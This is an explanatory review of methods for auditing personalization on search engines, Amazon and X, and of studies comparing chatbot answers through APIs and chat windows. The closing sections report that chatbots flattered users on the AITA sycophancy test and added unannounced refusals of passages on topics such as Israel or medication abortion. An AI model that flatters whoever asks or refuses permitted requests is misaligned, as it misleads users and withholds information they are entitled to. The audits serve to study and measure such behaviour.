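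Location may explain part of the difference between users' pages and the machine's. The nearest machine could be up to 50 kilometers from the user, a limit that the team had tested only on trending search terms. Results for those terms probably depend much less on location than results for nearby restaurants, for which Kliman-Silver and colleagues later found differences between points a mile apart. Being signed in made little difference, as signed-in users' pages differed from the machine's in 64% of searches and signed-out users' pages in 59%.

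### DuckDuckGo's 87 volunteers

DuckDuckGo's *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* (2018) was part of a public dispute with its competitor Google over what counts as personalization. The company asked volunteers across the United States to search Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern time on June 24, first in a private browser window while logged out and then in a normal window. Of the 87 people who sent complete results, 76 had used a desktop computer. In the private windows, 68% of these 76 received a page for "gun control" that nobody else received, compared with 57% for "immigration" and 92% for "vaccinations". DuckDuckGo concluded that Google tailors results to individuals even when they try to search anonymously.

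A Google spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that DuckDuckGo's study wrongly treated every difference as personalization and had not controlled effectively for time and location. DuckDuckGo had made some attempt to control for both. Everyone searched at the same hour, and the company replaced links to local websites with a placeholder so that two pages did not count as different just because each had its own local newspaper in the same position.

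Neither control was strong. People who search by hand at 9 p.m. may search minutes apart. According to Trusted Reviews, Google replied that even simultaneous searches can differ because it constantly updates its data centers. The placeholder removed only recognizably local links, but localization can also change which national websites appear. Google's objection about location also has a weakness, because Kliman-Silver and colleagues had found that location barely affected results for controversial topics. Unless Google had changed by 2018, location alone is unlikely to explain so many unique pages.

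More seriously, DuckDuckGo had no control twins, so nobody knows how many unique pages noise alone would have produced. The number might have been large, because DuckDuckGo counted a page as unique even if only two links had swapped places.

The study's most useful numbers are average edit distances, where a higher number means less similar pages:

| Query | Same user, private and normal window | Two random users, private windows | Five closest users, private windows |
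|---|---|---|---|
| "gun control" | 1.03 | 2.89 | 2.65 |
| "immigration" | 1.38 | 3.28 | 2.80 |
| "vaccinations" | 2.23 | 4.97 | 4.25 |

One person's normal and private windows gave more similar results than two people's private windows did. DuckDuckGo took this as proof that private browsing does not prevent tailoring. It does suggest that some influence on the results persisted when a person changed windows. Google may have recognized the person, but the influence could also have been their city, their type of computer, the data center that answered them or the A/B test to which Google had assigned their connection. Comparing only the closest users, presumably those who lived nearest each other, reduced the differences slightly. But with 76 people spread across the United States, even the closest may have lived far apart.

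DuckDuckGo's study therefore shows that Americans who searched for the same thing at about the same time got different pages, but it doesn't show that Google had personalized them. In May 2018, Search Engine Roundtable (2018) quoted Google's Danny Sullivan as saying that personalization was "very light" and that most people with the same language and location would see largely the same results. Testing that claim requires matching users on both language and location, which DuckDuckGo did not do.

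Part of the dispute was over whether localization counts as personalization. Google says it does not, whereas Hannák and colleagues say it does, as Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'* pointed out. Its later article, *How Google search personalization works*, called this largely a debate about semantics. But location also stands in for other traits, because places differ in income, race and politics. Two users who never see each other's news may not care whether Google sorted them by profile or by city. If auditors report the effect of location separately, readers can apply either definition.

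### Location, then language, then history

Damião and colleagues' 2025 audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict used automated browsers on DuckDuckGo, Google and Yahoo. It combined several of these features, adding them in steps.

In the first step, the browsers differed only in location, with local IP addresses from internet providers in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. In the second step, each browser also used the main language of its location (Hebrew, Arabic, Portuguese or English). In the third step, most browsers first visited 20 local news pages, either about the conflict or about subjects such as health and sports, and kept the cookies. A few browsers with no history ran alongside as controls.

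The browsers sent 27 queries about the conflict, such as "Gaza tunnels", and 27 general ones, such as "how to tie a tie". The third step used only ten of each. The team measured the difference between pages as 1 minus their rank-biased overlap. The table shows whether pages from different countries differed significantly more than pages from the same country, after a correction for the number of tests.

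| What varied between countries | DuckDuckGo | Google | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | No | No |
| Location and language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Location, language and history | Conflict queries only | Yes | No |

In the first step of the study by Damião and colleagues, location significantly influenced results only on DuckDuckGo, although their summary does not limit the finding to that search engine. This differs from the earlier finding by Hannák and colleagues, though they compared US states, not countries. On Google, differences between countries became significant only when Damião's team added language.

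The political slant of the news also varied with location. Human raters and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both found this when judging whether articles favored Israel or the Palestinians. They often disagreed about individual articles, however, and the model rated far more of them neutral.

Browsing history may have changed Google's results for conflict queries without increasing the differences between countries. Pages from different countries differed no more in the third step, which added browsing histories, than in the second. Within the third step, however, pairs of browsers without a history differed by 0.12 on average, while browsers with a history differed from those without by 0.22 to 0.24. This second comparison is more trustworthy because the browsers ran at the same time, whereas the steps took place on different dates during a war. But the control group had only two browsers per country,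 and reading about the conflict had about the same effect as reading about sports or health. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo showed no significant effect of history.

Adding features in steps does not separate their effects as well as crossing them would. In a crossed design, the auditor tests every combination of features, including unusual ones such as a Hebrew browser in New York. To see why this matters, imagine a search engine that favors Israeli websites only when the IP address and the browser language both point to Israel. The share of links to Israeli websites might then look like this:

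| | English browser | Hebrew browser |
|---|---|---|
| New York address | 10% | 10% |
| Israeli address | 10% | 40% |

An auditor who starts with an English browser in New York and changes the location first will find no effect. Changing the language next adds 30 percentage points, which the auditor will credit to language. Another auditor who takes the steps in the opposite order will credit the same 30 points to location. With all four combinations, either auditor can calculate the interaction, which is the part of the effect that appears only when both features change:

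40 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 30 points

Google's results in the audit resemble the bottom row of this table, with no detectable effect of location until the browser's language matched it. The results would look the same if Google responded only to language. Testing a Hebrew browser in New York would have shown whether location also mattered, but the audit did not include one.

Damião and colleagues acknowledge that testing every combination would take a lot of resources. Four locations, four languages and three kinds of history make 48 combinations. A smaller design with two locations, two languages and two histories could still separate the effects. It would need eight combinations, fewer than the twelve that the team ran in its third step. All eight could run at the same time, and every browser would contribute to the estimated effect of each feature.

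The stepwise design can show how much result pages differ between typical users in two countries, but not which feature causes the difference. Its browsers combine features that usually occur together. For example, most people in Israel with a Hebrew browser also have an Israeli IP address.

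## Do profiles and search histories change search results?

After an auditor accounts for noise and location, any remaining difference should reflect what the search engine knows about the user, such as their age or past searches. Hannák and colleagues measured this in two ways and got inconsistent results. Google results for 200 real people were 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ from a fresh account's results than two fresh accounts' results were to differ from each other. For 100 people on Bing, the figure was 15.8 points. But when they gave puppets particular ages, genders, searches, clicks and browsing habits, none of these features had a measurable effect.

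### Real users against fresh accounts

The team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each $2. They lived in 43 US states and were 18 to 66 years old. In the Google group, 84% used Gmail and 76% used YouTube, so Google had many opportunities to learn about them. Each participant routed their browser's traffic through a proxy (a relay computer the team controlled) and opened a web page that ran 80 searches automatically. For every search that reached the proxy, two scripts logged in to fresh accounts and ran the same search at the same time.

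The team compared the pages rank by rank, checking whether the first results matched, then the second, and so on. They used disagreement between the two fresh accounts as the baseline for noise. Real users' pages differed by more than this baseline at every rank, but the gap was smaller near the top.

Comparing results rank by rank can make small changes look large. If one new link appears at the top and pushes the others down a place, all ten ranks differ, although nine of the links are the same. The 11.7 points therefore do not mean that 11.7% of the links were different. Comparing by rank may also help explain why lower ranks differed more, since a new link shifts everything below it.

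### Giving a puppet a past

Besides the gender test, the team tested account profiles with declared ages from 15 to 65 and, on Bing, profiles with postal codes in five states. None of this changed the results.

Histories took more work. The team used data from Quantcast, a company that measured websites' audiences and scored each site on how strongly its visitors leaned toward each of 20 demographic groups, such as people over 65 or people earning more than $150,000. For each experiment, the team created 20 accounts that behaved like members of these groups, one account per group, and two that had no such history. The accounts built their histories in three ways:

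- **Searching.** Each account searched for the names of 100 websites a day that its group favored. For example, "amazon.com" became the query "amazon".
- **Searching and clicking.** The accounts ran the same kind of searches and also clicked on the matching site, going through several pages of results if necessary.
- **Browsing.** Each account visited five random pages on each of 50 websites a day. The team used only sites with Google's tracking cookies, because Google could not have seen visits to the others. It left Bing out of this test, since fewer than 1% of 1,500 leading sites carried Microsoft's cookies.

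The accounts then ran the standard 120 queries and repeated the whole routine for 30 days. Those with histories received nearly the same results as those without.

Hannák and colleagues wondered whether these histories were too varied for a search engine to use, so they also tried much simpler ones. On each engine, they gave ten accounts a favorite news site each, such as Fox News. Each account ran 24 news searches a day and clicked on its favorite site whenever it appeared in the top ten results. After 30 days, the favorite sites ranked no higher for these accounts, on average, than for a control account that never clicked on anything.

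### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The puppets' histories may have been too uninformative to affect the results. They were long, with a browsing account visiting 250 pages a day, but a search for "amazon" reveals little about a person, and the accounts' histories overlapped. Over the month, each searching account ran 3,000 searches typical of its group and 3,600 that all the others ran too. The histories also conflicted with the profiles. Even the account that searched like a person over 65 had the default profile of a 27-year-old woman. The news-site test is the best evidence against this explanation, because an account that clicks on Fox News several times a day for a month has shown an obvious preference.

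Thirty days is also short compared with the years of activity in a real account. However, if the effect of search history grew gradually, the puppets' results should have drifted apart over the month, and they did not. An effect that starts only after several months remains possible. Hannák and colleagues suggested that history matters only through the brief carry-over effect, which their 11-minute waits would have removed from the puppet experiments.

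Stored location is the explanation with the most direct support, at least for Google, and it would explain why participants got results for stores in different places despite sharing one IP address. Five of the ten queries with the most personalized results were "gap", "hollister", "home depot", "pottery barn" and "nike", all retailers or brands with stores. Google now confirms in *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* that it can use the general location of past searches when it lacks the current one, but a fresh puppet has no past searches from home.

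But stored location cannot explain everything, because the same top ten included "greece" and "human rights", which have no obvious local meaning. It explains very little on Bing, where "gap" and "hollister" were among the ten least personalized queries and the most personalized included "job creation", "tax cuts" and "abortion". Nobody has explained why real users' results for these political queries differed so much from a fresh account's.

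Two features of the experiments may also have contributed. Participants searched the unencrypted version of Google, while the fresh accounts searched the encrypted one, so the 11.7 points include the small effect of encryption that the team had measured in its pilot. But Google also switched off some kinds of personalization on unencrypted pages, so the figure could be too high or too low. The team also chose 30 of the participants' 80 queries specially for the user study. Real users' results may have differed most on those 30, and the puppets may never have run them.

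An auditor could test the location explanation by giving fresh puppets the participants' home cities and having both groups run the same queries. If the gap between the real users' results and the puppets' results nearly disappeared, location would explain nearly all of it. Any remaining gap would have to come from something else in the real accounts.

### Political searches in people's own browsers

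A later study replaced the proxy with software in the participants' browsers. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, recruited 187 people in the four weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Each person answered a survey and installed a Chrome extension that opened a normal and an incognito window and ran the same Google searches in both at once. Only the normal window had the person's cookies and logins.

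The extension started with 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump", "republican" and "China", and added the four suggestions that Google offered for each, for 105 in total. These searches produced 15,337 pairs of pages. The team defined personalization as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two pages in each pair. It weighted the results so that the first 13 counted for about 80% of the score, because they receive about 80% of users' clicks.

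Robertson and colleagues described the personalization they found as relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google than for people who were not, but it did not differ significantly between Democrats, Republicans and others. It was highest on the day after the inauguration, at 37.6% above its level on the last day of the study.

The design controls for location well, since both windows used the same computer and IP address. But it didn't compare identical windows, such as two incognito windows, so the scores include an unknown amount of noise. Suppose logged-out users scored 0.20 and identical windows would have scored 0.15. Logged-in users would then score 0.239. Subtracting the 0.15 of noise would leave 0.089 for logged-in users and 0.05 for logged-out users, making personalization 77% higher for logged-in users, not 19% higher. Noise might also explain the peak after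 the inauguration, when the news was changing quickly.

The effect of logging in doesn't show that Google used people's histories either. Hannák and colleagues found that a logged-in puppet received the same links as a puppet without cookies, but with about two changes in their order. The logged-in accounts had done little except run the same test queries, so the login itself seems to have caused the changes. In the 2018 study, a logged-in participant's normal and incognito windows differed in both login and history.

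The political findings have limits too. The score measures how much a person's two pages differed, not which sites became more prominent. If Google had shown Republicans more of Fox News and Democrats more of CNN, both groups could have had the same score. People who rated Trump at +1 or −1 on a scale from −5 to +5 had the highest scores, but the statistical tests treated every pair of pages as a separate observation, even pairs from the same person. With 187 people spread over 11 ratings, a few unusual participants could produce this result.

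### On Amazon, history changed the homepage

People search online shops as well as Google, and a shop has an obvious reason to use a customer's history. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra tested whether Amazon accounts that showed interest in anti-vaccine books would then see more misinformation. They ran 40 accounts for seven days in August 2020, including two control accounts and a twin for each.

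Every day, each of the other 36 accounts did one of six things:

- searched for a book
- searched for it and clicked on it
- clicked on it and added it to the shopping cart
- clicked on it and marked a positive review as helpful
- followed an author or other contributor
- searched for the book on Google

A third of these accounts used books that promoted health misinformation, a third used books that debunked it, and a third used neutral ones. Every account then ran 48 queries about vaccines.

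| What Amazon showed | Effect of the account's history |
|---|---|
| Search results in the default "featured" order | Unknown, because the twins' results rarely matched |
| Search results sorted by customer rating, lowest price or newest | None detected |
| Suggested queries in the search box | Little or none |
| Recommendations on the homepage | Changed if the account had clicked on books |

On the fourth day, every homepage recommendation that the team checked promoted misinformation for accounts that had clicked on a misinformative book each day, whether or not they also marked a review as helpful. Accounts that clicked on neutral books still got only neutral recommendations. Searching without clicking, following an author and searching on Google had no effect on the homepage.

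In the default order, which shoppers see unless they change it, accounts with histories received different results from the control. But the control and its twin also differed from each other, with an average Jaccard index below 0.8 and a Kendall's tau below 0.2. An audit without twins would have missed this noise and might have reported strong personalization. Juneja and Mitra drew no conclusion, because with only one twin they could not tell whether history had a smaller effect hidden by the noise.

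In *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, an independent audit of Amazon, Hussein and Eldardiry ran 13 accounts for 14 days and scored each page from −1 (everything debunks misinformation) to +1 (everything promotes it). Browsing vaccine products, adding them to a wish list or adding them to the cart did not significantly change the scores of search pages, but it did change homepages. This kind of score is less sensitive to noise, because swapping one neutral book for another leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, it can miss personalization that changes the products without changing their stance.

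Juneja and Mitra found more misinformation on the homepage after a click alone than after adding the book to the cart, but Hussein and Eldardiry found no significant difference. Juneja and Mitra suggested that Amazon pushes such products harder before a shopper shows any intention to buy. Their result may have a simpler explanation. Adding a product to the cart makes an extra row of recommendations appear on the homepage, and products in that row could dilute the others.

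Juneja and Mitra also reported more misinformation in the recommendations on product pages and in those shown after a shopper adds an item to the cart. This is weaker evidence of personalization, because the accounts were looking at different products. Anyone who opens an anti-vaccine book's page may see other anti-vaccine books there, and the team found this pattern in a separate test without logged-in accounts. To isolate the effect of history, accounts with different histories would have to open the same product's page.

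### Who a user is and what a user does

The product pages are an example of a more general problem, which is that puppets representing different types of people usually differ in both profile and behavior. An auditor might create a "young" puppet that declares an age of 25 and likes posts about video games, and an "old" puppet that declares an age of 65 and likes posts about gardening. If a social network shows them different amounts of political news, the cause could be the declared age or the likes.

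In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini and colleagues separate the two with a formula. Let S be the signal, such as the declared age, and let π (pi) be the user's policy, meaning the rule that determines how the user reacts to whatever the service shows. Y is the outcome, for example the share of posts that are political. The effect of changing the signal from s₀ to s₁ while the policy stays the same is:

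Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

E stands for the average over many accounts. An audit that compares the "old" and "young" puppets estimates something else, because the policy changes too:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

This difference combines the effects of declared age and behavior. Suppose 20% of the posts the young puppet sees are political, compared with 34% for the old one. A third puppet, which likes gardening content but declares an age of 25, sees 32%. Behavior then accounts for 12 of the 14 points and declared age for only 2. Without the third puppet, the auditor might attribute the whole difference to age.

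Hannák and colleagues tested profiles and search histories separately. Their age and gender tests varied only the profile and had every account run the same searches, while their history tests varied only the accounts' behavior. But no puppet combined a profile with a matching history, as real users do. If a search engine used age only when someone's searches also fitted that age, both kinds of test would have missed it.

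### 1,120 accounts on X

Morosini and colleagues applied their formula on X (formerly Twitter) for 24 days, starting on the day of the November 2024 US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, each combining demographic details from census data with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Each persona became a prompt for GPT-4o, which read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The comparison requires only that all accounts with the same persona follow the same policy, not that the model react as a real person would.

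The team planned 80 accounts for each persona and randomly divided them into four groups of 20. One group had profiles that matched the persona. The other three each differed only in the date of birth (for age), the display name (for gender) or the IP address (for location). The persona in the prompt never changed. The team measured how much more of certain kinds of content, such as political, toxic or polarizing posts, appeared in X's algorithmic "For You" feed than in its chronological "Following" feed.

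Averaged over all 14 personas, the signals had little detectable effect. The team tested 18 effects, three signals on each of six kinds of content, and two were significant at the 5% level. A higher declared age was associated with more toxic content, and a more urban location with less polarizing content. About one of the 18 would be significant by chance, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

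These averages do not rule out meaningful effects. The "For You" feed contained about 5 percentage points more political content than the "Following" feed. The estimated effect of a male name on that gap was 0.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.45 to 3.25.

The effects on individual personas varied in direction. For left-leaning posts, none of the three average effects was significant, but 7 of the 42 effects on individual personas were, when chance would produce about two. Across all six kinds of content, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice the number expected by chance. For each kind of content, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. If the same signal raises an outcome for some users and lowers it for others, the effects can cancel out in the average, and an audit that reports only the average will miss them.

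This evidence is suggestive, and Morosini and colleagues call it exploratory because they tested many effects with only 20 accounts in each group. The 252 tests are not independent. All three signals for a persona share one comparison group, so if that group saw unusual content, several false effects would appear together. Splitting each persona's comparison group into two identical halves and testing one against the other would show how many "effects" arise when nothing differs.

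The accounts also all follow the same rule for reacting to posts, but their reactions can differ. If X shows an account different posts because of its declared age, the account will like different posts, and X may respond to those likes. The formula includes this whole chain in the effect of age. That is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know what happens to users over time, but it cannot show how much of the difference in posts is X's direct response to the date of birth.

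In the study's most striking contrast, the share of toxic content was 80% higher in the "For You" feed than in the "Following" feed for left-leaning personas, but did not differ significantly between the feeds for right-leaning personas. The left- and right-leaning personas also reacted to posts differently, followed different accounts and could differ in age or location. The contrast therefore shows that X served different content to different kinds of users, but not which of their differences mattered.

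### What Google now says about history

Google says on its help pages that it uses account activity, such as saved searches, to personalize some results but not all, and only when this is likely to be more helpful. According to an older Search Engine Roundtable report, *Google Personalized Search*, Google's Gary Illyes said that personalized search used previous searches but not the user's age.

The statement about age agrees with the puppet experiments, but the one about searches does not seem to. That statement and the experiments could both be right if personalization is rare. If search history had replaced one result on the page for just one of the 120 queries, the average Jaccard index would have fallen by 0.0015, less than the 0.002 difference between identical browsers in the encryption pilot. An auditor looking for a rare effect therefore has to examine each query separately and repeat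 it often enough to distinguish a consistent change from noise.

The most recent test of whether a user's history changes Google's ordinary results, which Damião and colleagues ran in 2024, appears to contradict the company in a different way. As they read Google's policies, personalization is tied to an account and does not use browsing history from other websites. Yet the histories that seemed to change Google's results in their audit came from news sites, not Google accounts. The subject of the news pages hardly mattered, so the cause may be having cookies at all. Hannák and colleagues had also found that cookies alone could reorder Google's results.

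Auditors now have a better way to test the effect of history. Until 2026, one Google setting controlled both whether the company saved a person's searches and whether it used them for personalization, according to an email that Search Engine Roundtable published. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) reported in May that Google was splitting this into two settings. An auditor could build identical histories in several accounts and turn personalization off in half of them. Both halves would have the same behavior and saved history, so a difference above the noise floor would come from the setting. Some personal information would remain even with personalization off. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* says that turning it off does not delete saved home and work addresses or stop the search box from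 suggesting a person's own past searches.

History may matter more in Google's AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google’s AI Mode Checking For Personalized Information* (2026) quotes an announcement that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, could draw on users' earlier conversations and on places they had searched for or tapped in Search and Maps. This applied to users who opted in to an experiment. Someone who seemed to like Italian food and outdoor seating might then get suggestions to match. BGR's *Say Goodbye To Generic Results* describes a later feature that lets AI Mode use a person's Gmail and Google Photos with their permission.

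A puppet with a month of scripted searches cannot test most of this, because its account has no years of email, no photographs and no record of restaurants looked up on a map. To measure how such material changes AI Mode's answers, an auditor would have to add it to the puppet's account, or recruit real users and compare the answers they get with personalization on and off.

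## Must a chatbot audit use the chat window?

Auditors of search engines usually use the ordinary search page, but auditors of chatbots have mostly questioned a model through its API and then described the answers as the behavior of ChatGPT or Claude. Three studies published in 2026 sent the same prompts through both the API and the chat window. All three reported differences, but not all in the same direction.

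### What the API offers and what it leaves out

The API is cheap and easy to automate. A short program can send thousands of questions and collect the answers as plain text. The auditor can choose the model version, write the system prompt and often set how random the answers are. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) that many researchers also want to separate the model from any noise the chat product adds.

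An automated test is also easy to repeat, so auditors can watch a model over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that regularly asks several models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and records how often they refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 became much more likely to refuse passages about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Pasting thousands of passages into chat windows every few weeks would be too slow. But the system cannot show whether ChatGPT's users met the same refusals.

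An API request lacks the chat product's system prompt and tools, and a different model can end up answering it. In 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might move a sensitive conversation from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or to a model that reasons longer before answering. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does the same.

Some filters exist only in the chat product. An older Proof News article, *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, describes a reporter asking Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude answered that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while the claude.ai chatbot firmly rejected the idea. A single answer from each could differ by chance. Anthropic and Meta provided stronger evidence when they told Proof News that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. Some AI companies had also tried to dismiss the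 outlet's findings of inaccurate answers because its testers had used APIs.

The API also has no memory of past conversations and no user profile unless a developer supplies them. An auditor who wants to know whether ChatGPT uses what it has stored about a person therefore has to use ChatGPT. For other questions, the API might be an adequate substitute, depending on how closely its answers match those in the chat window.

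### Seven systems, nine tests, two routes

Wang and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison, from March 6 to May 24, 2026. They tested two ChatGPT systems (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three Claude systems (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two settings of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (Fast and Thinking).

The prompts came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six of them measure general abilities, such as school mathematics (GSM8K), academic knowledge (MMLU) and working out which person or thing a sentence refers to (WinoGrande). The six contain 28,659 questions, too many to put through a chat window repeatedly, so the team used a published selection of 858. It added 200 questions from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, and 200 from AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge.

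The ninth benchmark, AITA, measures sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whoever is asking. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of the 100 posts in the sample has a second version that reverses the perspective, so that the writer is in the wrong. A chatbot fails if it takes the writer's side in both versions.

Each system answered every question five times by each route, giving about 102,000 answers in all. The five runs do the work of control twins. The other controls also resemble those of search audits:

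| Possible confound | Control in search audits | Control in the chatbot audit |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | All accounts search at the same moment | Software sends each question by both routes within seconds |
| Different servers and A/B tests | One fixed server address and a control twin | One network, one type of subscription per company, and runs spread over several accounts |
| Earlier activity | New accounts, cleared cookies and waits between queries | New accounts, a new browser profile for each run, and chat history and memory switched off |
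| Changing web content | Simultaneous searches | Web search and other tools switched off where possible |
| Page layout | Compare only the main link of each result | Strip the formatting and grade both routes with the same software |

The timing control is as strict as any in a search audit. The software opened a session for every system and route, selected the model, prepared the question and waited to send it until all the sessions were ready.

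Chatbot auditors have less control over the server than search auditors do. Hannák and colleagues could send every query to one address, but a chatbot auditor picks a model's name from a menu and cannot see which machine, or even which exact version of the model, produces the answer. Wang and colleagues matched each menu entry to the closest model in the API, which they name as a central limitation. Some of the differences they found may come from comparing two slightly different models rather than from the layers around a single model.

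They did check whether the companies treated accounts differently, by giving the BBQ questions to three accounts on each of four systems. On two Claude systems and one Gemini system, accuracy varied by no more than 1.2 percentage points between accounts. On ChatGPT, one account scored 90.7% and the other two about 94%, a gap that could be due to chance.

The team gives two different accounts of how they controlled for earlier activity. In their main description, they opened a new chat for every question, but in an appendix they write that they asked the 200 BBQ questions one after another in a single session, so later questions arrived with a conversation history. This seems to have made little difference. When they repeated the test with a separate chat for every question, Claude Haiku's accuracy was 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and ChatGPT's was 93.7% instead of 93.9%.

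Switching off web search removes a large source of noise, but also a feature that many people use. Search auditors have no control this strong, because the changing index is part of what they study. The team could not switch off web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to search the web. Gemini may sometimes have searched anyway.

A team member checked 1,280 answers, nearly all of which the grading software had marked as wrong or unreadable, and agreed with the software's reading of 98.7% of them.

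### Lower scores and more noise in the chat window

Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat window (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the chat window, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). That is a substantial difference by the standards of the field, since GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with its reasoning switched off differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark when both were tested through the API.

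The average gap depends heavily on AITA, where it was 11.9 points. Across the other eight benchmarks, the gap averaged about 2.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the writer's side both times in 27% of the AITA pairs through the API and in 56% in the chat window, so an API audit would have missed about half of its sycophancy in the chat window. A few scores were better in the chat window. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points better there on BBQ and 3 points better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

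Answers were also less stable in the chat window. Test-retest agreement was 94.8% there and 96.9% through the API. The worst case was GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where agreement fell from 95.9% through the API to 77.5% in the chat window. An auditor who measured the noise floor through the API and then compared users in the chat window would underestimate the noise, whatever statistics they used for the repeated answers.

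The route also affected how the systems ranked. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by each route and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged only 0.52 across the benchmarks. On BBQ, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%).

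API rankings can still be useful despite the low average correlation. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. When systems are that close, noise alone can reorder them. Comparing the rankings from two batches of API runs would show how much of the reordering is unrelated to the chat window.

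### Why can't an auditor just add the hidden instructions?

If the company's system prompt caused the gap, an auditor could paste it into an API request and keep the convenience of the API. System prompts for many chatbots circulate publicly, although the copies may be incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues tried adding system prompts to API requests for five of their seven systems.

The system prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the chat window. Test-retest agreement in the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the chat window's 94.8%. The accuracy scores still did not match. The team reports an average mismatch with the chat window of 6.5 points without the system prompt and 6.4 points with it. The 45 individual results they list give smaller averages, about 3.8 and 4.2 points, but support the same conclusion.

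These two findings are compatible because agreement measures how often a system repeats its own answers, not whether it behaves like another system. Two students who retake a test can each repeat 95% of their own answers and still get different questions wrong.

The added prompts brought the API's average accuracy closer to the chat window's but moved some individual results further away. The API's average lead shrank from 3.4 points to about 0.5, so an auditor who looked only at the average would think the prompts had nearly solved the problem. But with the prompt, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 63% on HellaSwag, compared with 88% without it and 91% in the chat window. The prompt also made Claude Opus 4.6 less sycophantic on AITA, although the chat version was more sycophantic than the plain API.

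The team also varied the API's other settings, testing four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. None of the settings that control randomness significantly changed accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight tests, by 2.2 points. However, these tests didn't cover AITA and WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps between the API and the chat window. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chat window. Less reasoning is unlikely to explain that gap, because GPT 5.4 still scored 85% through the API with its reasoning switched off.

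The remaining possible causes include a different version of the model, hidden routing, filters and an outdated copy of the system prompt. An outsider cannot tell which are responsible. An auditor who only wants to know what users receive doesn't need to know the cause, but one who wants to use the API to predict the chat window's answers does.

### Are chat windows more cautious?

Benchmark questions mostly have right answers, but many complaints about chatbots are about what they decline to discuss. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on 100 sensitive prompts about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and subjects such as violence and drugs. One prompt was "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" They sent each prompt once by each route to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to ChatGPT running GPT-5, from one place in California during one week in October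 2025.

They then had four judges decide whether each answer was moderated, meaning roughly that it withheld or softened information. One judge was a pair of the study's authors working together. Two were language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the fourth was DeBERTa, a smaller model the team had trained to recognize censored answers.

| Judge | Gemini, API | Gemini, web | ChatGPT, API | ChatGPT, web |
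|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 55% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 84% | 69% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 81% | 13% | 86% |
| DeBERTa | 89% | 78% | 26% | 86% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions consistently moderate more than the API versions. The web figure is higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but the judges barely agree on what counts as moderation. Their estimates of the share of moderated ChatGPT answers from the API range from 13% to 69%. When the humans and the two language models decided which of two answers was more moderated, no pair of these judges had a Cohen's kappa above 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

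The human judges support the conclusion least. They found the web answer more moderated for 6 of the Gemini statements and the API answer more moderated for 4. For ChatGPT, the numbers were 3 and 1. GPT-4o's verdicts on Gemini split 18 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight if both routes were equally strict. Claude Haiku's 78 to 5 split for ChatGPT is too lopsided to be chance, but it may reflect how Claude Haiku judges more than how ChatGPT answers.

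The study also had no control twins, since the team collected only one answer per statement and route. The prompts differed slightly too, because the team put the instruction to act as "an expert at responding to statements" in the system prompt on the API but at the start of the user's message on the web.

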